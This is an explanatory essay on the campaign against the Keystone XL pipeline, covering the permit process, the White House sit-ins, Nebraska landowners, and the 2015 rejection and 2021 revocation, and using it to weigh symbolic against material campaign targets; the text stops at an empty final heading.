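# The Keystone XL pipeline campaign and the choice between symbolic and material targets

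## What was Keystone XL, and who could stop it?

Keystone XL was a proposed oil pipeline from Hardisty, Alberta, to Nebraska, where it would have joined existing lines to Gulf Coast refineries. The Canadian company TransCanada first applied to build it in 2008, and climate activists fought it from 2011. President Obama rejected it in 2015, President Trump approved it in 2017, and President Biden revoked the permit in 2021. The pipeline never opened. The Associated Press reported in *Fact Focus* (2026) that a successor company has since proposed a modified pipeline along part of the route.

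People still disagree about whether the campaign was worth the effort. Critics argued that the oil would reach the market some other way, so stopping one pipeline would do almost nothing for the climate. Defenders answered that the official estimates understated the pipeline's effect, and that the fight built a movement. The disagreement matters outside climate policy because every campaign, including current ones over AI safety, must decide where to use its limited people and money.

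### The oil and the line

Oil sands are deposits of sand mixed with bitumen, a heavy, sticky form of petroleum. Opponents usually call them "tar sands". Companies dig up Alberta's shallow deposits in open-pit mines and extract the deeper ones through wells. Bitumen is thicker than most crude oil, so extracting it takes more energy. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Keystone XL* (2017), a briefing for the US Congress, that bitumen also needs more refining because it contains less hydrogen and more carbon, sulphur and heavy metals. Producers thin bitumen with lighter hydrocarbons so that it can flow through a pipeline.

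Alberta's oil producers need pipelines because the province has no coast and many of the refineries that buy heavy crude are on the Gulf of Mexico, some 2,000 miles away. By 2004 the oil sands yielded a million barrels a day, and output then grew faster than the capacity to transport it. Sellers of landlocked crude had to accept large discounts, and some had begun shipping by train, according to the State Department's *Final Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement for the Keystone XL Project* (2014).

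When TransCanada proposed Keystone XL, it already had another pipeline, Keystone, under way. That line opened in stages in 2010 and 2011 and still operates. It runs 1,353 miles from Hardisty through North Dakota to refineries in Illinois, with a branch to the storage tanks at Cushing, Oklahoma. *Keystone XL Pipeline Project* (Parfomak, Pirog and colleagues, 2013) put the line's capacity at 590,000 barrels a day.

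The new line was to be wider, longer and more direct. TransCanada's July 2008 announcement, *Keystone Pipeline to Expand to Serve the U.S. Gulf Coast*, described 1,980 miles of 36-inch pipe from Hardisty to Port Arthur, Texas. The expansion would add 500,000 barrels a day of capacity, cost about US$7 billion and open in 2012. Oil companies had already agreed, subject to regulators' approval, to ship about 300,000 barrels a day to the Gulf for an average of 18 years.

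The State Department turned down the first application in January 2012. TransCanada then split off the southern leg, from Cushing to the Gulf, which needed no presidential permit because it crossed no border. In May the company applied again for the northern leg alone, and "Keystone XL" has meant that leg ever since. It would have crossed the border at Morgan, Montana, and run 875 miles through Montana, South Dakota and Nebraska to Steele City, where it would meet existing pipe. Its capacity was up to 830,000 barrels a day, with 100,000 of that set aside for oil from the Bakken field in North Dakota and Montana. By early 2014 the southern leg was finished, and opponents were fighting over the northern one.

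### The presidential permit

The federal government does not normally approve the routes of oil pipelines. (Interstate gas pipelines are different: they need a certificate from a federal commission.) A pipeline that crosses the border, however, needs a presidential permit. President George W. Bush laid down the procedure for oil in an executive order of April 2004, the White House's *Issuance of Permits with Respect to Certain Energy-Related Facilities*. Combined with US environmental law, it worked like this:

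1. The company applies to the State Department, which can ask for more information before it goes further.
2. The department prepares an environmental impact statement, the review of likely effects that US law requires before a major federal decision. It publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and publishes a final version. The review covers the whole line inside the United States, not only the crossing.
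3. The department asks for the views of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and of seven departments: Defense, Justice, Interior, Commerce, Transportation, Energy and Homeland Security. They have 90 days to answer.
4. The Secretary of State decides whether the pipeline would serve the national interest. This finding is the national interest determination.
5. The Secretary tells the eight agencies what the decision will be. If the head of one of them objects within 15 days and asks for the President to decide, and the two cannot settle the matter, it goes to the President.
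6. If nobody objects, the Secretary issues or refuses the permit. A permit can carry conditions.

The middle steps gave opponents many chances to slow the process. The EPA had no veto, but it rated the State Department's draft statements, and in July 2010 it rated the first one "Inadequate". The department published a supplement in April 2011, which the EPA also found short of information, and did not publish the final version until that August. The second application drew about 1.5 million public comments on its draft. About 99 percent were form letters organised by campaign groups, so the number is better evidence of the groups' reach than of wider public opinion.

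Environmental law could not block the pipeline by itself, because it requires officials to study the harm a project would do but lets them approve it anyway. The permit depended on whether the pipeline served the national interest, a term that no law or order defines. The State Department said it considered energy supply, foreign relations, economic benefits, environmental harm and climate policy, but it could weigh them as it liked. It reached opposite decisions with the same 2014 environmental statement available. It refused the permit in 2015 under Obama, then relied on the statement to grant the permit in 2017 under Trump, citing nothing new except recent correspondence with TransCanada.

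The permit process allowed a refusal, but few people in 2008 would have expected one. Agencies had generally used the process to settle the conditions of a permit, and the Congressional Research Service's 2017 report *Presidential Permit Review for Cross-Border Pipelines and Electric Transmission* called the 2015 refusal "a rare exception". Environmental groups had already fought two cross-border pipelines and lost both times, according to *Killing KXL*, a history by NRDC, one of the groups involved.

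### Why the decision came down to one person

The Secretary of State formally decided on the permit, but served at the President's pleasure and used a power that the President had delegated and could take back. Trump took it back in a 2019 order, under which permit decisions are "made solely by the President".

The power did not come from Congress either. Two federal district courts had considered the point in lawsuits over earlier oil sands pipelines. *Proposed Keystone XL Pipeline*, a 2013 legal briefing from the Congressional Research Service, summarized both rulings. In South Dakota, the Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate, a Native American tribe, sued over the first Keystone line. The court held that Congress had set up no federal scheme for oil pipelines, so the President alone could allow one to cross the border, under the constitutional power over foreign affairs. It added that the President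 could disregard a ruling against the permit. In Minnesota, the Sierra Club challenged a pipeline from Alberta to Wisconsin and also lost. The judge reasoned that presidents had issued such permits for many years and that Congress, by doing nothing, had accepted the practice.

Opponents still had some recourse to the courts. The same briefing concluded that judges could probably review the environmental statement, though not the permit. Lawyers at Harvard Law School have argued that the permit itself was arguably open to review too, because the 2004 order left the final decision to the State Department. Still, such a lawsuit mostly causes delay, since the department can correct its paperwork and decide again.

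Congress could have taken over the decision, because the Constitution gives it power over foreign commerce. It tried in December 2011 with a clause in a tax bill, under which the permit would take effect automatically after 60 days unless the President found the pipeline contrary to the national interest. This still left the decision to Obama, and it backfired. The State Department replied that 60 days was too short to study a new route through Nebraska, and refused the permit. Early in 2015 Congress passed a bill to approve the pipeline outright, and Obama vetoed it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so opponents could block the pipeline as long as the president was on their side. But the next president could still approve it.

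### States and landowners

A presidential permit covered only the facilities at the border. For the rest of the route, TransCanada needed approval from the states and narrower federal permits for things like river crossings. South Dakota's utilities commission approved the line in 2010, as did Canada's regulator (Krugel, *A look back at the Keystone XL pipeline drama*, 2026). Montana required a certificate from its environment department.

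Nebraska had no rules on where an oil pipeline could go, but a state statute gave pipeline companies the power of eminent domain, the compulsory purchase of rights over land. TransCanada needed only an easement on the farms it crossed, a permanent right to use a strip 50 feet wide (110 feet during construction), and the owner could go on farming above the pipe. If an owner refused to sell the easement, the company could go to court and take it in return for compensation. Many ranchers resented this, whatever they thought about climate change.

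The original route also crossed the Sand Hills, a region of wetlands and very shallow groundwater, and people in Nebraska feared for the Ogallala Aquifer, which supplies much of the state's water. In autumn 2011 the governor called a special session of the legislature, which passed two laws on pipeline routes. The State Department postponed its own decision to look for a route around the Sand Hills. TransCanada drew a new route, and the governor approved it in January 2013. Opposition in Nebraska had changed the route and delayed the project by more than a year, but had not stopped it. The new route also removed one of the strongest local arguments against the pipeline.

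### The parties

TransCanada, based in Calgary, later renamed itself TC Energy, and in 2024 it spun off the existing Keystone system into a separate company, South Bow. The government of Alberta promoted the oil sands abroad, and in 2006 it and the oil industry sponsored an exhibit about them on the National Mall in Washington. The building trade unions wanted the construction work, though there was less of it than politicians often implied. *Deconstructing Keystone XL*, from the Canadian sustainable business magazine Corporate Knights, gave a forecast of 1,950 construction jobs and 35 permanent ones. Not all unions supported the pipeline, and a nurses' union marched against it in 2013.

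On the other side, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a national group known for its lawyers and policy specialists, had worked against the oil sands since the mid-2000s. The Sierra Club, one of the oldest American environmental organisations, brought a large membership. The climate group 350.org, founded by the writer Bill McKibben, turned the dispute into a national protest, with more than 1,200 arrests outside the White House in 2011. Bold Nebraska, under its founder Jane Kleeb, organised farmers and ranchers, some of them Republicans. Indigenous nations opposed the project both near the mines in Alberta and along the route, where representatives of 16 tribes in three states disputed TransCanada's right to cross their land.

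These opponents had different goals. A rancher worried about groundwater might accept another route, while someone who objected to the oil itself would oppose the pipeline on any route.

### Symbolic, material and winnable targets

The Keystone XL fight was an outside campaign, meaning an attempt to change a decision through public pressure instead of negotiation with those in power. Anyone planning such a campaign has to pick a target, and arguments about which one to pick often treat two separate questions as one.

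Suppose some parents want a safer road outside a primary school. They could ask the headteacher for a road safety day, which they would almost certainly get. It might bring in more parents, but it would not slow the traffic. They could demand a bypass, which would remove most of the traffic but which the council cannot afford. Or they could ask for a pedestrian crossing at the gate, which the council can afford and which would protect children every morning.

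The safety day is a symbolic target, because its value lies mainly in what a win would signal or set in motion. The bypass and the crossing are material targets, because each would have a large direct effect on the problem. A target is winnable if the campaign has a fair chance of winning it, as it does with the safety day and the crossing. A target's winnability is separate from how much a win would change directly. The crossing does well on both. A target can also do badly on both, such as an apology the parents might demand from a minister who will never give one.

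Blocking an activity can have less direct effect than it seems to, because the same activity may continue elsewhere. This is called substitution, and it was the main objection to the Keystone XL campaign. Producers in Alberta could send their oil by train, as they already did with about 180,000 barrels a day by the time of the State Department's 2014 review. Gulf Coast refineries could buy heavy crude from Latin America or the Middle East.

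Indirect effects can be larger than they look. After the safety day, the parents have a mailing list, some money and a councillor who returns their calls, all of which can help them ask for the crossing. Movement capacity means the members, organisers, money, alliances and skills that a campaign leaves for later fights. A campaign uses these up as well as building them, so its contribution to capacity depends on how much remains at the end and whether the same people would have built more by working on something else.

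McKibben said, in remarks quoted by Corporate Knights, that the pipeline "won't by itself kill the climate" but was "the clearest place to make the fight". This is an argument for Keystone XL as a symbolic target. Whether it was also a material one depends largely on how much of its 830,000 barrels a day would have been extracted and shipped to refineries without it.

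## Why did campaigners choose this pipeline, and how did they win in 2015?

350.org joined the fight over Keystone XL late. Indigenous organisers had started the wider campaign against the oil sands in 2006, when three women from the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation in Alberta went to a summit in Minnesota and told the Indigenous Environmental Network about the mines near their community. The network and local people then began pressing governments and financial institutions. Dozens of groups in both countries joined them over the next few years, according to Commons Library's *How Defeating Keystone XL Built a Bolder, Savvier Climate Movement* (2021), a history sympathetic to the activists. NRDC and its allies had already lost two pipeline fights, the second in 2009, when the Obama administration approved a pipeline called the Clipper.

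Landowners on the route had other reasons to object. In July 2010 a pipeline in Marshall, Michigan, spilled more than a million gallons of diluted bitumen into a tributary of the Kalamazoo River. The heavy oil sank, fouled 36 miles of river and drove 150 families from their homes for good. The spill was a turning point for ranchers along the Keystone XL route, according to Inside Climate News' *Requiem for a Pipeline* (2021), and scores of landowners went to court to stop TransCanada from taking easements. In Nebraska, Kleeb's group surrounded the governor's mansion with flashlights to "spotlight" his complacency, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Choking the Oil Sands*.

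National climate groups had just lost their main fight when a bill to limit US emissions passed the House but failed in the Senate. Republicans then won control of the House in November 2010, which ended any realistic hope of passing another such bill. If these groups wanted a win soon, they needed one that did not depend on Congress.

### The case for Keystone XL

In the spring of 2011 McKibben was teaching at Middlebury College in Vermont. During a class discussion about Martin Luther King, he began to wonder whether civil rights tactics could work again, according to Jane Mayer's New Yorker article, reprinted by Common Dreams as *The Pipeline Protests* (2011). He had also spoken to the NASA climate scientist James Hansen, who warned that exploiting the oil sands would mean "game over" for the climate. That June the two men and nine others signed an open letter, *Join us in civil disobedience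 to stop the Keystone XL tar sands* (Barlow, Berry and colleagues, 2011), in which they asked readers to come to Washington in August and risk arrest outside the White House.

The organisers picked this pipeline mainly because Obama could refuse the permit on his own. "For once, the Republicans can't filibuster this," McKibben said in Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Protests Shift to Blocking Keystone XL Pipeline Approval*, referring to the Senate rule that lets a minority block a bill. He compared talking to Congress about climate change to talking to a cat. He said politicians could not work miracles but occasionally got to make a "straight-up decision", and that this was one.

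In a press release for the protest, which Ethical Markets published as *A Call for Civil Disobedience on the Keystone XL Pipeline* (2011), McKibben went further, saying that "the president has total control" and that "Congress can't get in the way". He was too optimistic about Congress. On the day the letter came out, a House committee voted 33 to 13 for a bill that would have made Obama decide by 1 November, and Congress intervened at least twice more over the next four years.

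A decision on the permit was also clearly coming within months, which gave volunteers a reason to turn up that summer. The letter said that the administration would grant or deny the permit by 5 September, and the organisers planned three weeks of arrests leading up to that day. They had the date wrong, since the State Department was aiming for the end of the year.

Obama had also made promises that the campaign could hold him to. The letter reminded readers of his claim that the seas would start to rise more slowly once he was elected. It suggested that protesters wear their old Obama campaign buttons, and noted that he had asked supporters to keep pressing him once he was in office. It is harder for a president to dismiss supporters who ask him to keep his word than an attack from opponents.

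Finally, people were already fighting the pipeline. The letter praised a coalition that ran "from Nebraska farmers to Cree and Dene indigenous leaders". McKibben described 350.org's part as a "small contribution" that made a national issue out of something that had mattered mostly to people in the pipeline's path.

These are mostly reasons to think the campaign could win, or at least be heard. The letter also included a careful claim about direct effects. "Winning this battle won't save the climate," according to the letter, but losing would make runaway climate change much more likely. The organisers saw the pipeline as more than a symbol. By contrast, campaigners were willing to overlook Obama's broken promise to put solar panels on the White House roof because they saw the panels as mostly a symbolic gesture.

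In June 2011 the pipeline had one accessible decision-maker, but few people outside the campaign thought it could win. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had said she was "inclined" to approve the pipeline. Mayer reports that "energy insiders" polled by the National Journal in 2011 were almost unanimous that the permit would go through. The letter itself predicted approval unless activists applied "serious pressure". Jamie Henn of 350.org later said, "You don't often find perfect fights like that", but he had helped to run the campaign and was speaking after it won.

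### Two weeks of arrests

The sit-ins ran every day from 20 August to 3 September 2011. The Nation's *Keystone Cops* reported that more than 2,000 people had pledged to take part and that the organisers planned to send them in groups of 75 to 100 a day. By dividing the volunteers up, the organisers could keep the protest going for two weeks, whereas a single mass arrest would have been over in an afternoon.

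Campaigners required volunteers to promise to be peaceful in words as well as actions, to look dignified and to attend a training session first. These rules appeared in a letter in The Nation, *Bill McKibben, Naomi Klein Call for Civil Disobedience on Tar Sands*, which told volunteers to dress "as if for a business meeting". McKibben wanted the public to see the protesters as the conservatives and the people changing the atmosphere as the radicals. The letter also asked for older volunteers, partly because an arrest record would harm their careers less than a student's.

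Each group sat or stood at the White House gates with banners reading "Climate change is not in our national interest", a reference to the legal test for the permit. The Park Police warned them three times to move, then handcuffed those who stayed. Anyone could leave before the third warning. The blog Democracy Gone Astray (2011) reported that on the second day, 20 of the 66 people in the line did so and police took away the other 46.

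The organisers had expected police to let people post bail and go home, but police kept most of the first group, including McKibben, in jail for two nights. He later said officers had told him that they did not want two weeks of protests and hoped rough treatment would deter the others. He got a note out of the jail that read, as he recalled in Waging Nonviolence's *Entirely surrounded*, "We don't need sympathy, we need company." New volunteers arrived the next day, and within a few days the police gave up on long detentions. Matt Leonard, the lead organiser, thought they had realised that the protesters would fill the jails.

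Organisers counted 1,252 arrests by the end of the sit-ins, more than 200 of them on the last day, as Nunez (2011) reported in *White House Sit-Ins End, but Keystone XL Fight Isn't Over*. Some accounts give 1,253. The sit-ins were the American climate movement's largest act of civil disobedience up to then.

The protest also led the public to see the permit as Obama's decision rather than the State Department's. A researcher on climate activism, writing in The Conversation, listed this shift as one of three strategies that helped the campaign. Far more journalists follow the president than follow federal permit reviews. 350.org recruited volunteers online and circulated photographs and video of the arrests, so people who would never read an environmental impact statement saw a dispute centred on Obama.

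Established environmental groups united behind the protesters. During the arrests, the leaders of organisations as different as Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund told Obama that there was "not an inch of daylight" between their position and the protesters', Common Dreams (2011) reported. This unity was unusual, since many of the same groups had disagreed about the Senate climate bill a year earlier.

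White House staff noticed too. According to Commons Library, they telephoned the organisers to ask them to stop. At a meeting, the staff said that refusing a major pipeline permit was politically impractical and asked what else would end the protests. The activists answered that nothing else would. This account comes from the activists' side. If it is right, the White House still expected to approve the pipeline at that point but was already looking for a way to calm opponents.

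### The delay and the first refusal

On the last day of the sit-ins, McKibben met a senior White House official and told him that protesters would not attack Obama, but would turn up wherever he went and ask to hear from the man who had made the 2008 speeches. Over the next weeks, people wearing Obama buttons met the president at almost every stop of his jobs tour. Volunteers crowded into his campaign offices, and some wealthy Democratic donors hinted that they would not fund his re-election.

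Meanwhile, emails showed that the State Department had let TransCanada play a large part in choosing the firm that studied the pipeline's environmental effects, and the department's inspector general opened an investigation. Nebraska's Republican governor and both its senators opposed the project. In early November, Obama said he would take responsibility for the decision himself, a day after his press secretary had said it belonged to the State Department.

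On 6 November, exactly a year before the election, protesters formed a ring around the White House while Obama was reportedly out playing golf. Waging Nonviolence put the crowd at over 12,000, and Reuters at more than 10,000. In *Stand Up to Keystone XL Pipeline and Unite for Clean Energy*, NRDC's president had urged supporters to go. Nobody planned to break the law this time.

Four days later the State Department announced that it would study new routes through Nebraska, which would take until at least early 2013. A Reuters story carried by Inside Climate News, *U.S. Puts Tricky Keystone XL Pipeline Decision Past 2012 Election* (2011), described the government as "bowing to pressure from environmentalists". Officials denied it. They cited the Sand Hills "over and over", according to *XL delay keeps Sand Hills in spotlight* (Morton and Hammel, 2011). Kerri-Ann Jones, the assistant secretary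 in charge, said that the decision was not political and that the message about the Sand Hills had been growing stronger since the end of August (quoted in NRDC's *New Environmental Review for Keystone XL Tar Sands Pipeline Makes Sense*).

The Sand Hills were a real concern, but they do not explain the timing of the delay. The wetlands were as fragile in August, when the department's final environmental statement on the same route found that the project would have "limited adverse environmental impacts". By November, though, Nebraska's politicians were in revolt and thousands of Obama's own supporters had surrounded the White House. Nebraskans gave the department a reason for delay that it could defend in public, and the national protest made delay more attractive to the administration. It is hard to say which mattered more. An analyst quoted by Reuters thought the administration was simply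 trying not to antagonise either side.

TransCanada said it still expected to win. Congress then tried to force a decision within 60 days, and in January 2012 Obama accepted the State Department's advice to refuse the permit. The White House's *Statement by the President on the Keystone XL Pipeline* (2012) called the refusal "not a judgment on the merits of the pipeline" and blamed the deadline. The oil industry did not believe him. American Petroleum Institute's *An Illogical Decision, Not An Arbitrary Deadline* (2012) quoted Senator Richard Lugar, who pointed out that the department normally took up to 90 days for this stage and had already used 75 when it paused the review, so another 60 should have been enough. The lack of a Nebraska route for the department to judge weakened this argument.

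Some activists also doubted that they had won much. Waging Nonviolence's *President Obama rejects Keystone XL pipeline for a second time* (2012) warned that Congress had given Obama "a huge out" and that there was no sign he would refuse an oil sands pipeline after the election.

### The half that was built

In the statement refusing the permit, Obama also mentioned a possible pipeline from Cushing to the Gulf, the southern leg of Keystone XL. TransCanada made that leg a separate project the next month, and in March 2012 Obama spoke at the site in Cushing and promised to speed it up.

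Most of the large climate groups then concentrated on the northern half, which they had a better chance of stopping. Some people in Texas felt abandoned. Cindy Spoon, a student arrested at the White House in 2011, said that Keystone XL had always been one project running to the Gulf, but that this "became inconvenient for national groups".

Spoon and her friends joined David Daniel, a landowner whose property lay in the path of the southern leg, and built a village of linked platforms high in his trees. When the bulldozers came in September 2012, activists climbed up and stayed. TransCanada cut a path around them, outside the strip of land it was supposed to use, so the activists put up a 40-foot pole in the new path, and Maggie Gorry sat on top of it for 48 hours. Blockades like these slowed construction and put some of the protesters in serious danger, but the company finished the line.

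The southern leg is a useful comparison because the company, the oil and many of the protesters were the same. But it didn't need a presidential permit, so no single official could stop the project by refusing one and also depended on the protesters' votes for re-election. Texas was also friendlier to oil companies than Nebraska was, so the permit is not the only difference. Still, the result supports the organisers' original reasoning that the border crossing gave them a chance in the north. People who cared about the whole pipeline lost out because of that choice.

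### The Sierra Club breaks its rule

For 120 years the Sierra Club had limited itself to "lawful means". In January 2013 its board suspended the rule so the club could take part in a protest against Keystone XL. Staff and board members had joined sit-ins before, but only as private individuals, according to Mother Jones' *Sierra Club Turns to Civil Disobedience to Stop Keystone Pipeline* (2013).

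In its announcement, the Sierra Club (2013) credited its ordinary methods of lobbying, lawsuits and local organising with stopping more than 170 new coal plants and securing the retirement of 129 old ones. But it argued that time was short and that the movement could not risk losing "a single major battle". The board limited the exception to this protest, which the club's president called "a one-time event" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Sierra Club President Arrested During Keystone XL Protest* (2013).

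On 13 February police arrested 48 people at the White House. Democracy Now! reported that they included the club's executive director, Michael Brune, along with Hansen and the civil rights leader Julian Bond. Police had arrested far more people in 2011, but this time those arrested included the head of one of the country's largest and most cautious environmental groups. A few days later an estimated 50,000 people attended a climate rally on the National Mall.

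### Obama's climate test

Obama had said little in public about the pipeline's effect on the climate until June 2013, when he said in a speech at Georgetown University that it would serve the national interest only if it "does not significantly exacerbate the problem of carbon pollution". According to the White House transcript, he added that its net effects on the climate would be "absolutely critical" to the decision.

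This new standard seemed to mean, as the legal commentator James Coleman noted, that a pipeline could lower oil prices or improve energy security and still be rejected. In 2011 the government had talked about wetlands in Nebraska, so the president's decision to make carbon the main question was a large step for the campaign.

The pipeline stood a good chance of passing this test. The State Department's draft review had already found that it would have little effect on emissions, and The Washington Times (2013) took the speech as a "wink and a nod" that approval was coming. Obama had left himself free to approve or reject the pipeline. The final review in January 2014 did not settle the matter, and when the department asked the public whether the pipeline was in the national interest, it received more than three million submissions in 30 days.

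On 2 March 2014, more than 1,200 young people marched from Georgetown University to the White House in a protest called XL Dissent. On the way, they stopped at the house of John Kerry, who had succeeded Clinton as Secretary of State, and unrolled a mock oil spill in the street. At the White House, some of them zip-tied themselves to the fence, according to *Hundreds of Students Arrested Outside White House at Keystone XL Pipeline Protest* (2014). The Park Police counted 398 arrests. The Carletonian, a college newspaper, reported that the students paid $50 fines and went home. 350.org's press release, *Keystone XL Protest at the White House Leads to Mass Arrests* (2014), said that 86,000 people had signed a pledge to commit civil disobedience if Obama approved the pipeline. The signers were threatening a much bigger protest than in 2011, although signing an online pledge takes far less commitment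 than going to jail.

### Ranchers, tribes and the Nebraska courts

For the next protest, in April 2014, ranchers, farmers and tribal leaders from along the route camped on the National Mall for six days, with tipis and a covered wagon. They called themselves the Cowboy and Indian Alliance. Common Dreams (2014) reported that on the first day they poured a bucket of water from family wells on the route into the reflecting pool at the Capitol and rode down the Mall on horseback. Several thousand people marched with them that Saturday, according to In These Times' *'Cowboy Indian Alliance' Takes a Stand Against Keystone XL*.

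The alliance had taken years to build. Ranchers and Native American tribes in northern Nebraska had a history of tension, and Bold Nebraska brought them together through events, including a barn-raising for renewable energy and a concert by Willie Nelson and Neil Young on a family farm. Kleeb said the trust they built made them hard to divide. The alliance also made it harder to describe the pipeline's opponents as city liberals who knew nothing about rural life.

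Landowners also fought the pipeline in court. In 2012 Nebraska passed a law, LB 1161, that let the governor approve the pipeline's route, which allowed TransCanada to force owners to sell rights over their land. Some owners sued, arguing among other things that the legislature had no right to hand this power to the governor. In February 2014 a district judge agreed and struck the law down, which left TransCanada without a valid route through the state. The State Department put off its decision again that April, while the appeal was still undecided.

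The landowners lost the appeal in January 2015 even though four of the seven judges on the Nebraska Supreme Court thought the law unconstitutional and none said that it was valid. Nebraska's constitution requires five votes to strike down a law, so the court threw out the lower court's ruling. *The Fifth Judge*, an article in the Nebraska Law Review, notes that this left the constitutional question unresolved. Supporters and opponents agreed that the decision was now back with Obama, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Nebraska Supreme Court vacates lower court's Keystone XL ruling*.

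### The veto and the rejection

Republicans had won the Senate in November 2014 and made the pipeline a priority. Fortune's *Obama's Keystone veto leaves pipeline project in limbo* (2015) reported that their bill to approve it passed the House by 270 votes to 152. That was 12 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto with the same number voting. Obama vetoed the bill on 24 February 2015. In his message, published as The White House's *Veto--S. 1* (2015), he objected that Congress was trying to "circumvent longstanding and proven processes". This objection, like the refusal in 2012, was about procedure and did not show campaigners what he would decide.

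On 2 November 2015 TransCanada asked the State Department to suspend its review while the company sorted out its route with Nebraska's regulators. Many people suspected that it wanted to wait for a Republican president, according to Inside Climate News' *Obama Rejects Keystone XL on Climate Grounds, 'Right Here, Right Now'*. Delay had helped the pipeline's opponents for four years, but now the company was seeking it. The department turned the request down, and on 6 November Obama announced that Kerry had refused the permit and that he agreed with the decision.

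### What produced the 2015 decision

The "key consideration" in the State Department's *Record of Decision and National Interest Determination* was that a permit "would undermine U.S. climate leadership" and so make it harder to persuade other countries to cut their emissions. Talks on a global climate agreement were due to open in Paris at the end of the month, and the department argued that foreign governments would see the decision as a test of whether the United States would make difficult choices.

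The department did not claim that the pipeline itself would do much harm to the climate, writing that it was "unlikely to significantly impact the level of GHG-intensive extraction" (GHG stands for greenhouse gas). On a literal reading, Keystone XL came close to passing the test Obama had set in 2013, but the government refused it because of how approval would look abroad. In The White House's *Statement by the President on the Keystone XL Pipeline* (2015), Obama complained that the pipeline had taken on an "overinflated role" in politics and said it was no "express lane to climate disaster". But he said approving it "would have undercut" the country's "global leadership".

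Paris clearly mattered, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In 2009, the year of the Copenhagen climate talks, Obama's administration approved the Clipper pipeline, which also carried oil sands crude across the border, and nobody treated that permit as a test of American resolve. Obama's situation explains some of the difference, because by 2015 he had new power plant rules and an agreement with China to protect, and no more elections to fight. But foreign governments could hardly have treated the Keystone XL permit as a test if it had stayed obscure. The historian Douglas Brinkley said that once the grassroots movement mobilised, Keystone XL "went from a routine infrastructure project to the symbol of an era". The government's reason for refusing the permit depended on that change, which the campaign had largely brought about.

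The campaign also needed time, because the State Department would probably have approved the pipeline if it had decided on schedule in 2011. Protesters and Nebraskans together pushed the decision past the 2012 election, Congress's deadline forced TransCanada to start again, and the landowners' lawsuit kept the route in doubt for most of 2014. The landowners never won a final judgment, and their case ended ten months before Obama rejected the pipeline, so it helps to explain the delay but not the rejection.

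Cheaper oil made it politically easier for Obama to refuse the pipeline, but it did not give him a reason to. By November 2015 petrol cost $1.27 a gallon less than three years before, unemployment was down to 5 percent, and the United States was producing more oil than it imported. Obama used these facts in his speech to argue that the country did not need the pipeline. The State Department also noted that volatile oil prices made it hard to know how fast oil sands production would grow. Yet prices had already dropped sharply when 270 members of the House voted for the pipeline in February 2015, and TransCanada still wanted to build it.

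The researcher in The Conversation concluded that probably no single factor was responsible, but that the activists could "rightfully take some credit". That seems right, if perhaps a little cautious. Without the protests, it is hard to see why Obama would have taken the decision on himself, or why anyone at the Paris climate summit would have cared about it. Even with them, he would probably have approved the pipeline in his first term if the decision had not been delayed. The organisers helped cause the delays, but in 2011 they could not have known that oil would be cheap and the summit close by the time he decided. A Republican could equally have won the presidency in 2012. The refusal did not bind Obama's successors, and TransCanada said its options included a new application.

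## Why was the permit cancelled in 2021, and has the decision lasted?

The November 2015 refusal lasted 16 months. In his first week in office, President Trump invited TransCanada to apply again, and the State Department granted the permit in March 2017. The company now had the president's support and the permission it had sought since 2008, but it still had not built the main line through the United States when President Biden revoked the permit in 2021.

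### A permit but no pipeline

TransCanada still needed a route through Nebraska. The state law behind its old route was of doubtful validity, so the company applied to the Public Service Commission, the state's elected utility regulator. In November 2017, days after the older Keystone line leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil in South Dakota, the commission approved Keystone XL by three votes to two. State law did not let the commissioners consider the risk of spills. But they rejected the company's preferred route and chose one further east, part of which ran beside the older line. Opponents appealed and lost in the Nebraska Supreme Court in August 2019. Meanwhile, TransCanada had to negotiate with new landowners, and opponents could now argue in federal court that the 2014 environmental statement had not studied the new route.

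The federal case went to Brian Morris, a district judge in Montana. In August 2018 he ordered the State Department to study the new route. In November he threw out the department's approval and blocked construction until the department corrected its review. He found that it had relied on old assumptions about oil prices and had not considered the combined emissions of Keystone XL and the Clipper pipeline. He also found that it had left out recent information on spills and had not finished surveying the route for cultural sites.

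Morris also objected to the department reversing, in 2017, its 2015 finding about American leadership on climate change without properly explaining why. A new government may change policy, but an agency must give reasons for discarding its own earlier findings. The 2015 refusal therefore left a written record that made the reversal easier to challenge.

Trump responded by taking the State Department out of the process. On 29 March 2019 he revoked the old permit and signed a new one himself. The Supreme Court has ruled that the president is not an agency. According to lawyers at Harvard Law School, presidential decisions therefore do not have to comply with the main environmental statutes, and courts cannot review them under ordinary administrative law. In a report carried by PBS, the law professor Richard Pierce called the new permit "a very clever approach that might well work". In June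 an appeals court dismissed the old case as moot and lifted the ban on construction, but the company still lost the 2019 construction season. Opponents also sued over the new permit, and the courts had not reached a final decision in that case when Trump left office.

The new permit covered only the border crossing. Keystone XL also had to cross hundreds of rivers and streams, and the company planned to use a general permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which lets pipelines cross water without a separate permit for each crossing. In April 2020 Morris ruled that the Corps had renewed this general permit without consulting wildlife agencies about endangered species, as the law required. His order at first affected pipelines nationwide. In July the Supreme Court let other pipelines keep using the general permit during the appeal, but not Keystone XL. TC Energy, formerly TransCanada, put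 off most of its American pipe-laying until 2021.

### Alberta bets on an election

Two weeks before the ruling on water crossings, Alberta put public money into the pipeline. Its government provided C$1.5 billion in equity in 2020 and a C$6 billion loan guarantee in 2021, according to paNOW's *Fact File* (2026), a Canadian Press fact check. TC Energy committed to building the line only with this support, three years after it got the first permit. The lawsuits were not the only cause of delay, since a company sure of its profits might have started sooner and would hardly have needed a province to share the risk.

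In May 2020 Joe Biden, by then the presumptive Democratic candidate, promised to cancel the permit. Alberta had invested in the pipeline seven months before the election, so its investment in effect depended on the result.

Biden revoked the permit on 20 January 2021, his first day in office. In his order, he cited the 2015 finding that the pipeline would not serve the national interest, and said that keeping the permit would be inconsistent with his economic and climate policies. He did not need a new study or any agency's agreement, because Trump had given the president sole authority over the permit to keep the courts out, and the 2019 permit itself allowed a president to revoke it at any time.

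TC Energy had built the short border crossing and laid some pipe in Canada when it abandoned the project on 9 June 2021. Texas, Montana and other states had sued, arguing that Biden needed the consent of Congress to revoke the permit. A judge dismissed their case in January 2022 because the project no longer existed, so the court never decided whether the revocation was lawful.

### How delay became cancellation

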